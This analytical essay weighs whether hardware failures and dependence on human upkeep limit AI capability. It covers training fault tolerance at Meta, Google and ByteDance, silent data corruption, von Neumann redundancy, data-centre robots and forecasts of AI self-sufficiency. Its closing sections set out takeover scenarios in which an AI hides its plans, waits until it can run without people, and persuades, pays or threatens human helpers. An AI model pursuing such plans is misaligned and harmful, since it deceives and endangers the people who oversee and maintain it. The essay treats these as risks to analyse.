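If a machine fails every 30 minutes and each save takes one minute, the best interval between saves is just under eight minutes, and the job loses about a quarter of its time. If a save takes five seconds, the best interval is a little over two minutes and the loss drops to about 7%. The share of time lost grows with the square root of the number of parts, so a machine with 100 times as many parts loses only ten times as large a share.

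For Llama 3, Epoch AI estimates that each save took about 2.5 seconds and that the loss was therefore 2.1%. It calculates that saves of this length would become unworkable at around 70 million GPUs, because failures would then occur as fast as the machine could save. If each GPU copied its state into the memory of four others instead of writing it to storage, the limit would rise to about 560 million.

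These limits are too generous because the rule leaves out the time to restart. If the whole job stops for a time r after each failure, it loses a further share r/M, which grows in proportion to the number of parts. Epoch AI puts recovery from storage at about five minutes. With 600,000 GPUs, less than a hundredth of 70 million, failures would then arrive as fast as the job could recover from them. Epoch AI expects spare servers and copies in memory to make recovery faster, but Meta's experience suggests that this is harder than it sounds.

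### What happened at 100,000 GPUs

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's training jobs on about 32,000 GPUs spent 95% to 97% of their time on useful work. Those jobs had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, with eight in each server, would have a failure every 50 minutes. The paper puts the actual interval at 18 minutes, so the failure rate grew faster than the number of parts.

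Restarting got slower too. Connecting the GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 of them and about 200 seconds with 98,000. A full restart took up to ten minutes, even with spare GPUs standing by and a lot of engineering work. A job that stops for ten minutes in every 18 spends only 44% of its time training. By the same arithmetic, training would make no progress at around 180,000 GPUs, even if restarts got no slower.

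This is the best evidence for the argument that large machines break down too often. It shows that the usual way of training, which needs every GPU to work at the same time, was already failing at a size companies have reached.

Meta's solution was to let training continue when some GPUs fail. Salpekar and colleagues divided the cluster into 12 groups of 8,192 GPUs, each group with a complete copy of the model. The groups train on different data and combine their corrections after every step. When a GPU fails, only its group has to restart, and the other 11 continue. The repaired group copies the current parameters from a healthy one and contributes a correction of zero to its first step. This brings it level with the others without making up the work it missed.

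A failure now stops the whole cluster for about three minutes instead of ten. For the other seven minutes of the repair, the cluster works at 11/12 of its speed, so the useful share of each 18 minutes is

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

This figure is calculated from one short test and is probably a little high for the system as tested. In that test, the cluster stopped for about three minutes when the group failed and for another 100 seconds when it returned. The calculation uses a total of three minutes, which seems to depend on two fixes that Meta had made but not yet tested at full scale. With the measured delays, the formula gives 72%.

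Training with a group missing could also make the model worse, since some steps then use less data. Salpekar and colleagues tested this by training small models on 256 GPUs while repeatedly shutting groups down. Progress fluctuated for a while, but the finished models were about as good as usual. Nobody has repeated the comparison at full scale, which would be extremely expensive.

Google uses a similar method. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that after a local failure, training continues on the remaining chips within tens of seconds, at about 97% of normal speed until the failed part recovers. Previously, training waited ten minutes or more for replacements. The chips sit in blocks of 64, and *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes how switches with tiny moving mirrors redirect light between the blocks to bypass a broken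 one. A full Ironwood machine has 144 blocks, so it can run four large jobs of 32 blocks each and still have 16 spares.

Without such switches, a job that used the whole of Ironwood would need all 2,304 of its host computers to work at once. If each were available 99.9% of the time, all of them would be available at once only 10% of the time.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, concentrates on fast recovery. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that saves its progress after every training step while slowing the job by less than 0.9%. When something goes wrong, the system removes a whole group of suspect machines without first identifying the faulty one, and brings in spares that have already run self-tests.

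| Training job | Chips | Useful time |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance (Wan and colleagues) | 9,600 | up to 97% |
| Llama 3 (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*) | 16,384 | over 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 (Jouppi and colleagues) | several machines of 8,960 | 93% |
| Meta (Salpekar and colleagues) | about 32,000 | 95–97% |
| Meta, restarting the whole job | about 98,000 | 44% (calculated) |
| Meta, restarting one group | about 98,000 | 80% (calculated) |

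The companies may count useful time differently. *FailBench* (2026) notes that no earlier published study had compared the recovery methods on the same cluster with the same failures, so the table can't show whose method is best. It does show that clusters of up to about 32,000 chips lose little time and the largest lose a good deal more.

Still, a loss of this size is small compared with the growth in compute. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a fall from 97% to 80% useful time sets a company back by about seven weeks. Even a fall to 44% sets it back by only about six months. Breakdowns would be a real barrier only if they brought the useful share close to zero, as would eventually happen if each one meant restarting the whole job. Engineers are already planning for larger clusters. *SPARe* (2026) simulated one with 600,000 GPUs, in which groups of GPUs also do some of one another's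 work, and found that this improved training time by 40 to 50% over simpler methods. But real clusters have performed worse than predicted before.

Large machines can break down less often than their size suggests. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a figure from Meta of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs. From that, the formula M = m/n, in which the time between failures shrinks in proportion to the number of parts, predicts a failure every 30 minutes for a job the size of Llama 3. That is about six times as often as Meta observed in its Llama 3 cluster. Engineers can also change the failure rate of each part. On Meta's 32,000-GPU jobs, faulty GPU arithmetic was once the leading cause of interruptions, but it fell to fourth place after engineers fixed particular faults and isolated bad chips.

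### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Spare groups and saved copies are forms of redundancy. Von Neumann (1952) proved that redundancy can make a computer reliable even if all its parts are unreliable, as long as they are not too unreliable. He presented the proof in lectures that year, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*.

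His simplest method is to build three copies of a circuit and let a further part pass on the majority result. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, and the part that counts the votes makes a mistake with probability ε. The majority is wrong when at least two copies are, which has a probability of 3η² − 2η³. After allowing for mistakes in counting, the chance of a wrong result is

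η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If each vote-counter errs 1% of the time (ε) and each input is wrong 10% of the time (η), one round of voting reduces the error to 3.7%, a second to 1.4%, and further rounds bring it close to 1%. The error can't fall below 1%, because the last vote-counter can always make a mistake. If ε is 1/6 or more, voting increases the error, and after enough rounds the result is no better than a coin toss.

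This method requires ε < 1/6, but meeting that condition does not guarantee that it will work for every circuit. Von Neumann's construction for any circuit needed parts that fail less than 0.73% of the time. A second construction, which replaced single wires with bundles, raised that limit to 1.07%. Mathematicians later found exact limits for some kinds of circuit. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) puts the limit at (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%, for one standard kind built from two-input gates.

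Building a reliable computer from unreliable parts can take a lot of extra hardware, but making it even more reliable takes relatively little more. In 1952, von Neumann considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes that each make a mistake 0.5% of the time. For it to run for eight hours between errors, a bundle of about 14,000 wires would have to replace each wire, which he called impractical with the technology of the time. But a bundle only 25% larger would make the machine about 1,600 times as reliable.

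Modern chips are far from these limits. A GPU that does 10^15 operations a second and fails once in 50,000 hours completes about 10^23 operations between failures. The comparison is rough, since von Neumann was concerned with wrong results and most GPU failures are stoppages, but it explains why a cluster needs a few spares and not 14,000 copies. Brains are also evidence against the general claim that fragile parts rule out a capable system, since people think well for decades even though their brain cells misfire and die.

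A weak point of redundancy is that it assumes independent failures. Suppose groups of k GPUs hold copies of the same state, so that a training run loses its state only if all k fail within one step. With N GPUs, a run of length T, steps of length s and one failure per server in a time m, the expected number of losses is

F = (T/s) × (N/k) × (s/m)^k

For a 60-day run on 100,000 GPUs, with ten-second steps and a failure every 8,000 hours per server, Epoch AI's formula gives about a 1 in 320 chance of losing the state if two copies are kept, and about 1 in 1.4 billion if three are kept. Companies would be unwise to rely on the second number, because a fire or a power cut can destroy all three copies at once. For this reason, they also keep checkpoints on separate storage.

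### Errors that nobody notices

A checkpoint doesn't help against a failure that nobody detects. Sometimes a faulty chip produces a wrong number and keeps running, which engineers call silent data corruption. In training, the chips combine their results after every step, so one wrong number can spread through the whole cluster, and the next checkpoint will save it. Someone defending the argument from breakdown could reasonably say that the largest machines will finish their work but produce wrong results.

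Silent errors are rare on any one chip but occur regularly in a large cluster. *Gemini* (2023) predicted that one would affect training every week or two. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to them. On Meta's later jobs with 32,000 GPUs, 37 of 678 interruptions involved silent errors or similar numerical faults, and engineers traced all 37 to seven servers. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion jumped to values above ten million.

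Finding the faulty chip can take days. *SDCs in the Wild*, a ByteDance study of 23 GPUs with such faults, found that the usual tests miss more than 60% of them. Some faults appeared only as the chips aged. The faults also often depended on the data the chip was processing, so a chip could pass a general test and still fail in real work.

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) found that some silent errors look like harmless noise, while others stall training or make the loss shoot up. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) compared healthy servers with servers known to make such errors, and found that the errors can lead training to a different set of parameters. These parameters are not necessarily worse, because training already involves a lot of randomness.

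Engineers now look for these errors while the job runs. Google's system repeats any step that produces suspicious numbers and compares the results from each chip. Ironwood chips also redo a random sample of their calculations when part of the chip would otherwise be idle. Jouppi and colleagues report that this has caught defective chips that every other test had missed, without any loss of speed. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, by Lei, Zheng and colleagues, describes another detector and lessons from 35 million GPU-hours.

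These counts leave out errors that nobody found, so the true rate is unknown. But developers test the finished model, and they would notice if corruption had ruined its ability to do mathematics or write software. Hidden damage is therefore less a reason to doubt a model's capability than to worry about how it behaves in rare situations that nobody tests.

### Brittle software and wrong answers

Lanier argued that faster chips would not produce superintelligent machines, because software was not improving along with them. He wrote that software "breaks before it bends", since one small mistake can stop a whole program, and larger programs contain more parts that don't fit together. For example, he described a laptop that took an hour to index its files. Ten years later, a much faster laptop needed all night, because the amount of data had grown more than the speed. He joked that a Windows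 crash would save humanity from the robots, and predicted "a planet of helpdesks" where almost everyone would eventually be occupied with maintaining computers.

Lanier left open whether the trouble comes from human error or from the nature of software. He also contrasted fragile programs with living things, and did so again in a later essay. In Cato Unbound's *Reply to Lanier* (2006), the programmer Eric Raymond objected that biology is brittle too. A single mutation in certain genes can badly deform a fruit fly, and DNA relies on error correction just as digital storage does.

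A stronger reply is that AI did not develop as Lanier expected. He thought somebody would have to write an intelligent program, or get one to evolve, and saw no sign that anyone could. Neural networks instead learn their abilities from examples, and the program that trains them is small compared with what they learn. Software has since become one of AI's strongest fields.

The programs that run the training are still brittle, though. In one month at ByteDance, large training jobs crashed 62 times because a program tried to use memory it wasn't allowed to access. Wan and colleagues traced 41 of these crashes to code that the company's engineers had written and 21 to hardware or other infrastructure. Redundancy doesn't help with bugs in the code, because every copy of a program has the same bug, but ByteDance's system can go back to an earlier version of the code and continue from there. At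 Meta, software bugs caused about 7% of the interruptions on 32,000 GPUs. So Lanier was right that software breaks easily, but a crash in the training code delays training and doesn't limit what the finished model can do.

Wrong answers are a separate problem from breakdowns, since a model can make mistakes even when its hardware and software work perfectly. If a task takes 1,000 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it has only a 0.004% chance of getting them all right. But as with hardware failures, those odds apply only if the model can't recover from a mistake. A model that runs its own code, or submits a proof to Lean, can find the mistake and try again.

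Many tasks offer no such check, and voting among copies of one model doesn't meet von Neumann's condition that errors be independent, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. Doubters therefore have a better case about errors in long, hard-to-check work than about broken chips. But these errors don't come from the machine's size, heat or wear, so this isn't an argument from physical limits.

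### Why running a model is easier

Breakdown is mainly a problem for training, because a trained model runs on far fewer chips. If one copy runs on eight GPUs, each of which fails on average once every 50,000 hours, that copy will fail about every 260 days. A company running 10,000 copies will see one fail about every 38 minutes, but the other 9,999 will keep running.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a copy used to generate text can restart in under a minute, because it only has to reload its parameters. At that speed, each copy loses on average about a quarter of a second a day. If a copy fails in the middle of a long task, its progress is mostly the text and files it has produced. Another copy can read them and continue, as long as the system has saved them.

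The argument from breakdowns therefore fails if it assumes that AI needs a month of unbroken computation. Training can continue after interruptions, and Meta completed Llama 3 despite hundreds of them. A finished model also doesn't depend on any particular machine. Its parameters are a file that can outlast every chip in the cluster that trained it, as long as somebody keeps supplying working hardware to run it on.

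## Whether dependence on human upkeep limits capability

AI systems depend on people to power, repair and replace their machines, and some writers think this limits what AI can become or do. To judge this claim, it helps to know what people supply and how soon an AI system would start to fail without it.

### What a frontier AI system needs from people

Suppose one kind of support stops at a large data centre while everything else continues. As rough estimates:

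| What stops | What happens | How soon most capacity is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Chips slow down, then shut off to avoid damage | Minutes |
| Grid electricity | Batteries and diesel generators take over until the fuel runs out | A day or two |
| Technicians | Broken servers, cables and pumps stay broken | Months |
| Spare parts | Technicians strip some machines to repair others | Months to years |
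| New chips | Old chips fail and nothing replaces them | Years |

The need for new chips is the least urgent but the hardest to meet, since only a few companies can make advanced ones. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that a GPU lasts five to seven years. As a rough check, GPU problems interrupted training on Meta's Llama 3 cluster about 250 times in 54 days, a rate of about one interruption a year for every ten GPUs. A restart fixes many such problems, so probably well under a tenth of the GPUs fail permanently each year.

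The world's raw AI compute recently grew about 2.6-fold in a year, so over 60% of it is less than a year old. If every chip factory closed tomorrow, existing AI systems could keep running for years, though laboratories would struggle to train much larger ones. If everyone stopped work at once, AI would stop much sooner, because power stations need fuel and operators and the grid would probably fail within days.

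Few of the people who keep AI running work in data centres. Microsoft employed 325 people across all its data centres in Texas, according to a 2024 company report cited by Advisor Perspectives (2025). About 6,000 people are building the giant Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, but Texas Standard reports that only about 300 jobs will be permanent. Information Age's *Meta's robots threaten data centre jobs* cites an analysis that found 15 to 300 workers at a typical AI data centre, and 1,000 planned for Meta's enormous Hyperion site in Louisiana. Oracle (2026) puts the figure higher, at typically over a thousand per site as operations grow, but Oracle builds such sites and so has an interest in advertising the jobs.

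The supply chain behind the data centres employs far more people than the data centres themselves. *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee about when AI could manage without these workers. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees.

### Being superhuman and doing without people

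Writers who argue from AI's dependence on human upkeep mostly conclude only that AI could not do without people, not that it cannot be superhuman.

The blog Economics from the Top Down (2023) makes one of the boldest versions of the argument from dependence. It argues that minds can't exist without bodies, that only evolution is known to produce bodies that sustain themselves, and that until AI has such a body, "the existential risk posed by AI is precisely zero." *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, is more cautious. It supposes for the sake of argument that AI becomes better than humans at almost any cognitive task, but points out that people would still have to mine its metals, build its chips and run its power stations. It therefore treats superhuman capability and dependence as compatible.

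A machine can depend on people for upkeep and still be more capable than they are. From 1985 the physicist Stephen Hawking couldn't speak and needed nursing care around the clock. He went on doing important physics, including a 1992 argument that the laws of nature prevent time travel. He would have died without his nurses, but that didn't make them equally good at physics. Chess programs also depend on people to power their computers, and they still beat those people at chess.

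A defender could reply that Hawking's nurses helped him stay alive but did not help with his physics, while people both maintain AI systems and contribute to their intellectual work. They write much of the text AI learns from, choose its problems and check its answers. If an AI system needed an expert's help at every step, that would limit its capability. But this is dependence on human thought, not on upkeep such as replacing a fan, which contributes nothing to a proof.

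### Whether upkeep grows faster than capability

An argument that dependence on human upkeep limits machines' capability needs a further premise, such as that the work of maintaining machines grows faster than what they can do.

If training methods stay fixed, dependence on human upkeep probably does limit capability. Upkeep grows roughly in proportion to the amount of hardware, so a step in performance that required ten times as many machines would also require about ten times as many repairs. Starting from Hyperion's 1,000 permanent staff, three such steps would require about a million workers.

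But if upkeep grows in proportion to hardware, it remains a constant share of the total cost, so this argument is the same as the argument from exponential cost. The share is also small. The analysis cited by Information Age found about one permanent job for every US$33 million invested. If each job costs $150,000 a year, annual staffing costs are less than half a percent of the investment. Replacing chips that last six years costs far more, about 17% of their purchase price each year.

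Upkeep would set a limit of its own only if it grew faster than the number of machines. Meta's largest training jobs offer slight evidence of this, since interruptions rose faster than the number of GPUs, though they mainly wasted computing time.

Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, modelled upkeep in more detail for a data centre in orbit, where sending a technician would be extremely expensive. Each megawatt of computing would need about 70 repairs or replacements of worn parts a year, plus 323 to 349 swaps of working equipment for newer versions. More than four fifths of the operations would therefore be upgrades. Robots would spend 560 to 700 hours a year on each megawatt. If that scales in proportion, a gigawatt would take as many hours as 280 to 350 full-time workers put in, which is close to the permanent staff expected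 at Abilene.

The need to replace chips limits how many can be in use. If factories make F chips a year and each lasts L years, the number in use cannot settle above F × L. Ten million chips a year with a six-year life would support at most 60 million. This limit matters most for whether AI could outdo humanity's combined effort. But replacements are usually better than the chips they replace, so total computing power can keep growing after the number of chips levels off.

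### Whether "superhuman" should include physical work

Upkeep also bears on capability if capability is defined to include physical work. Dettmers defines AGI this way and calls physical work the largest sector of the economy. By that definition, an AI that can't replace a cable lacks part of the ability AGI requires.

Definitions of AGI differ on whether it must do physical work. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which could include physical jobs. Wikipedia's definition covers only cognitive tasks. Dettmers can reasonably use the broader definition, and it is a useful reminder that even a very intelligent system would leave a lot of work undone if it had no hands. But choosing that definition doesn't make AI any worse at cognitive work, just as failing a test of manual skill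 wouldn't have made Hawking a worse physicist.

Even if capability includes physical work, Dettmers doesn't show that machines can't do that work. Dettmers writes that most robotics problems are solved in controlled environments and that China already has fully automated factories. Machines may also be able to do tasks that aren't worth automating, such as Dettmers's example of stitching sleeves onto T-shirts.

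Lee gives better reasons to doubt robots. The human hand has a great many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts, while a robot prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. Lee thinks steel and plastic may never match the human body, and that robots might need a different technology that takes decades to develop. Cotra thinks the main problem is the AI that controls robots, which better AI could fix.

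If Lee is right about the bodies, smarter software will help less than Cotra expects. But a human hand is a physical object, so its abilities can't be physically impossible. The difficulty of building one is a reason to think that machines won't surpass people at physical work soon, or with present technology, but it isn't a reason to think they never will.

### What self-sufficiency would require

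Cotra's test for self-sufficiency is that if every human suddenly died, AI systems could go on making more copies of themselves indefinitely.

To pass this test, AI systems would first have to use robots to maintain power stations, cooling and buildings. Then they would have to replace the chips, which means mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching circuits onto them and making the machines that do the etching. They would also have to cope with new problems, such as pollution from their own industry or a solar storm that damages the grid. Cotra says AI clearly couldn't do all this in January 2026.

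The robots would wear out too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot works 10,000 hours in its lifetime, repairing it takes 2,000 hours of other robots' work, and building its successor takes 5,000, including the mining and chip-making. That leaves 3,000 hours for power stations and data centres. If the robot lasts only 6,000 hours, it falls 1,000 hours short of covering its own repair and replacement, and the robot population shrinks. This is why Lee cares as much about how easy robots are to repair as about what they can do.

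Chip-making also depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that sufficiently capable AI could rediscover the rest by trial and error. But AI Impacts argues that an AI couldn't be confident of running the whole supply chain until it had tried, and that an AI trying to run chip factories and a power grid would be hard to hide.

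Self-sufficiency also depends on how widely people deploy AI. A system might be able to run a power grid with robots, but if people still run the grid themselves, the robots won't be in place when the system needs them. Cotra expects deployment to lag behind capability by at most a couple of years in most cases, because AI companies and their suppliers will race to automate.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not by early 2036. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. They disagree partly about the last jobs to be automated. Lee expects companies to buy specialised robots that do 95 to 99% of a task and hire people for the rest, because that is cheaper than buying a humanoid robot. If the work now takes tens of millions of people, the last 1% would still take hundreds of thousands, who would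 have to be spread across mines, telephone poles and crawl spaces around the world.

### Robots in data centres in 2026

Data-centre repair is a good early test of whether robots can take over upkeep from people, because the work is indoors, the equipment is standard and the owners are rich. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which summarises reporting by WIRED, describes trials of robots that swap cables, restart servers and reseat parts. Two two-armed robots have practised cabling at a Meta site in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. They are still slower than people and work under supervision.

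One Meta worker estimated that a successful cabling robot could take over up to 80% of the work in some roles. But Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots can't yet handle the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems, and the head of a robotics company told WIRED that there was still "no provable working solution". Meta says it needs more skilled workers.

Microsoft's robotics group, CRAFT, has gone further on one task. The group reports on its web page that a robot removed and replaced every connector on a switch for GB200 chips, the generation before the GB300. It also built a chopstick-like tool that parts tangled cables so that a second arm can reach the socket. These demonstrations suggest that machines can do delicate repairs, but Microsoft still describes the fully automated data centre as a vision for the future.

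By late 2026, robots can do some of the physical work in the easiest part of the chain, slowly and with people watching. That fits Lee's forecast better than Cotra's, although two years of trials are weak evidence of what robots will be able to do in ten years.

### How fast robots could replace the workforce

Forethought uses the term "industrial explosion" for the way physical production might speed up after AI overtakes people at cognitive work. At first, AI would direct manual workers, perhaps through cameras and earpieces, telling each one what to do next. Forethought guesses that this could double each worker's output, that better-run organisations could triple output, and that people moving from office work to manual work could double it again. Together these make a twelvefold gain, which Forethought rounds to tenfold.

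This early stage doesn't require AI to be self-sufficient. Some Meta technicians already complain that the company wants "smart hands", people who follow an AI's instructions rather than solve problems themselves. Lee thinks AI could in theory direct a whole society this way a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, though he doubts people would put up with it.

After that, robots would take over the physical work, including making more robots. Forethought bases its estimate of how fast they could multiply on factories. American manufacturers used buildings and equipment worth about twice their annual output, so putting all of that output into new factories would double the stock in roughly two years. Better management by AI might shorten this, and Forethought settles on about one year. Later, very small machines might copy themselves in days, as fruit flies do.

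The doubling time matters a great deal. Suppose there are 100,000 humanoid robots today and AI needs 30 million, one for each person now doing the work. Reaching 30 million takes just over eight years if the number doubles every year, and 49 if it doubles every six years, as the world's total stock of robots most recently did. These results are close to Cotra's ten years and Lee's fifty. Neither derived a forecast this way, but they clearly disagree in large part about how fast robots will multiply.

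Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) is sceptical of the comparison with fruit flies. It accepts that biology proves fast doubling is possible, but notes that nobody knows whether AI's machines would double as fast as insects. The article recommends choosing one technology, stating what the AI can do, and working out how long that AI would take to build it. The only public example it identifies is Damon Binder's design for a simple solar power system, which an economy with plenty of robot labour could double in weeks.

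That method is promising and could settle more than general arguments about growth. But Binder's estimate assumes plentiful robot labour, which Lee doubts. A self-sufficient AI would need both solar panels and advanced chips, and the panels are much simpler to make.

### Which dangers depend on self-sufficiency

Self-sufficiency matters most for the fear that AI could kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND lists four things an AI would need to do so. It would have to intend to cause human extinction, control dangerous physical systems, get help from people while hiding its plans, and keep running without human support. The last is necessary because some people would survive the initial disaster, and by then the society that ran the power stations would be collapsing.

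An AI that wanted to survive would have a further reason to wait, because killing the people who maintain it would also destroy it. This reasoning fails if the AI does not want to survive. AI Impacts compares that case to murder-suicide, which some people commit even though they gain nothing from it. Dependence therefore makes extinction by AI less likely but does not reduce the risk to "precisely zero".

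Many other harms don't require self-sufficiency. People can use a dependent AI for fraud, surveillance or war. A faulty system can cause a disaster by accident even when all its technicians are at work. People may also hand over so many decisions that they can't easily take them back. For this reason, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) recommends that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making. Cotra thinks AI could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still relying on people for physical work.

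Richards and colleagues reply that a superintelligent AI would understand that it depends on people and would protect them, since people are as fundamental to AI as oxygen-producing plants are to us. They expect people and AI to cooperate rather than come into conflict. They also see each step towards full automation as a chance for people to notice the danger and intervene.

The comparison with plants is less comforting than it is meant to be. People need plants and animals and protect some of them, but they also clear forests and keep billions of animals in factory farms. An AI that needs workers has a reason to keep enough of them alive and willing, but that doesn't give it a reason to keep everyone alive or to leave anyone free. The Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We’re Not Talking About* similarly suggests that such an AI would act as a "cruel optimizer" rather than a destroyer.

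The protection may also be temporary. *You are Underestimating The Likelihood* quotes the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who replied that hardware breakdown is a good argument against AI suddenly killing humans, but not against it "gradually automating away all humans". The checkpoints help only if somebody is willing to stop at them, and companies have strong commercial reasons to keep automating.

An AI could also get the help it needs by persuading, paying or threatening people. AI Impacts considers this hard while the AI needs cooperation from workers all over the world. It would get easier as the number of essential workers fell. Cotra wants researchers to track how many people AI needs, because once that number falls to the thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing helpers could be enough.
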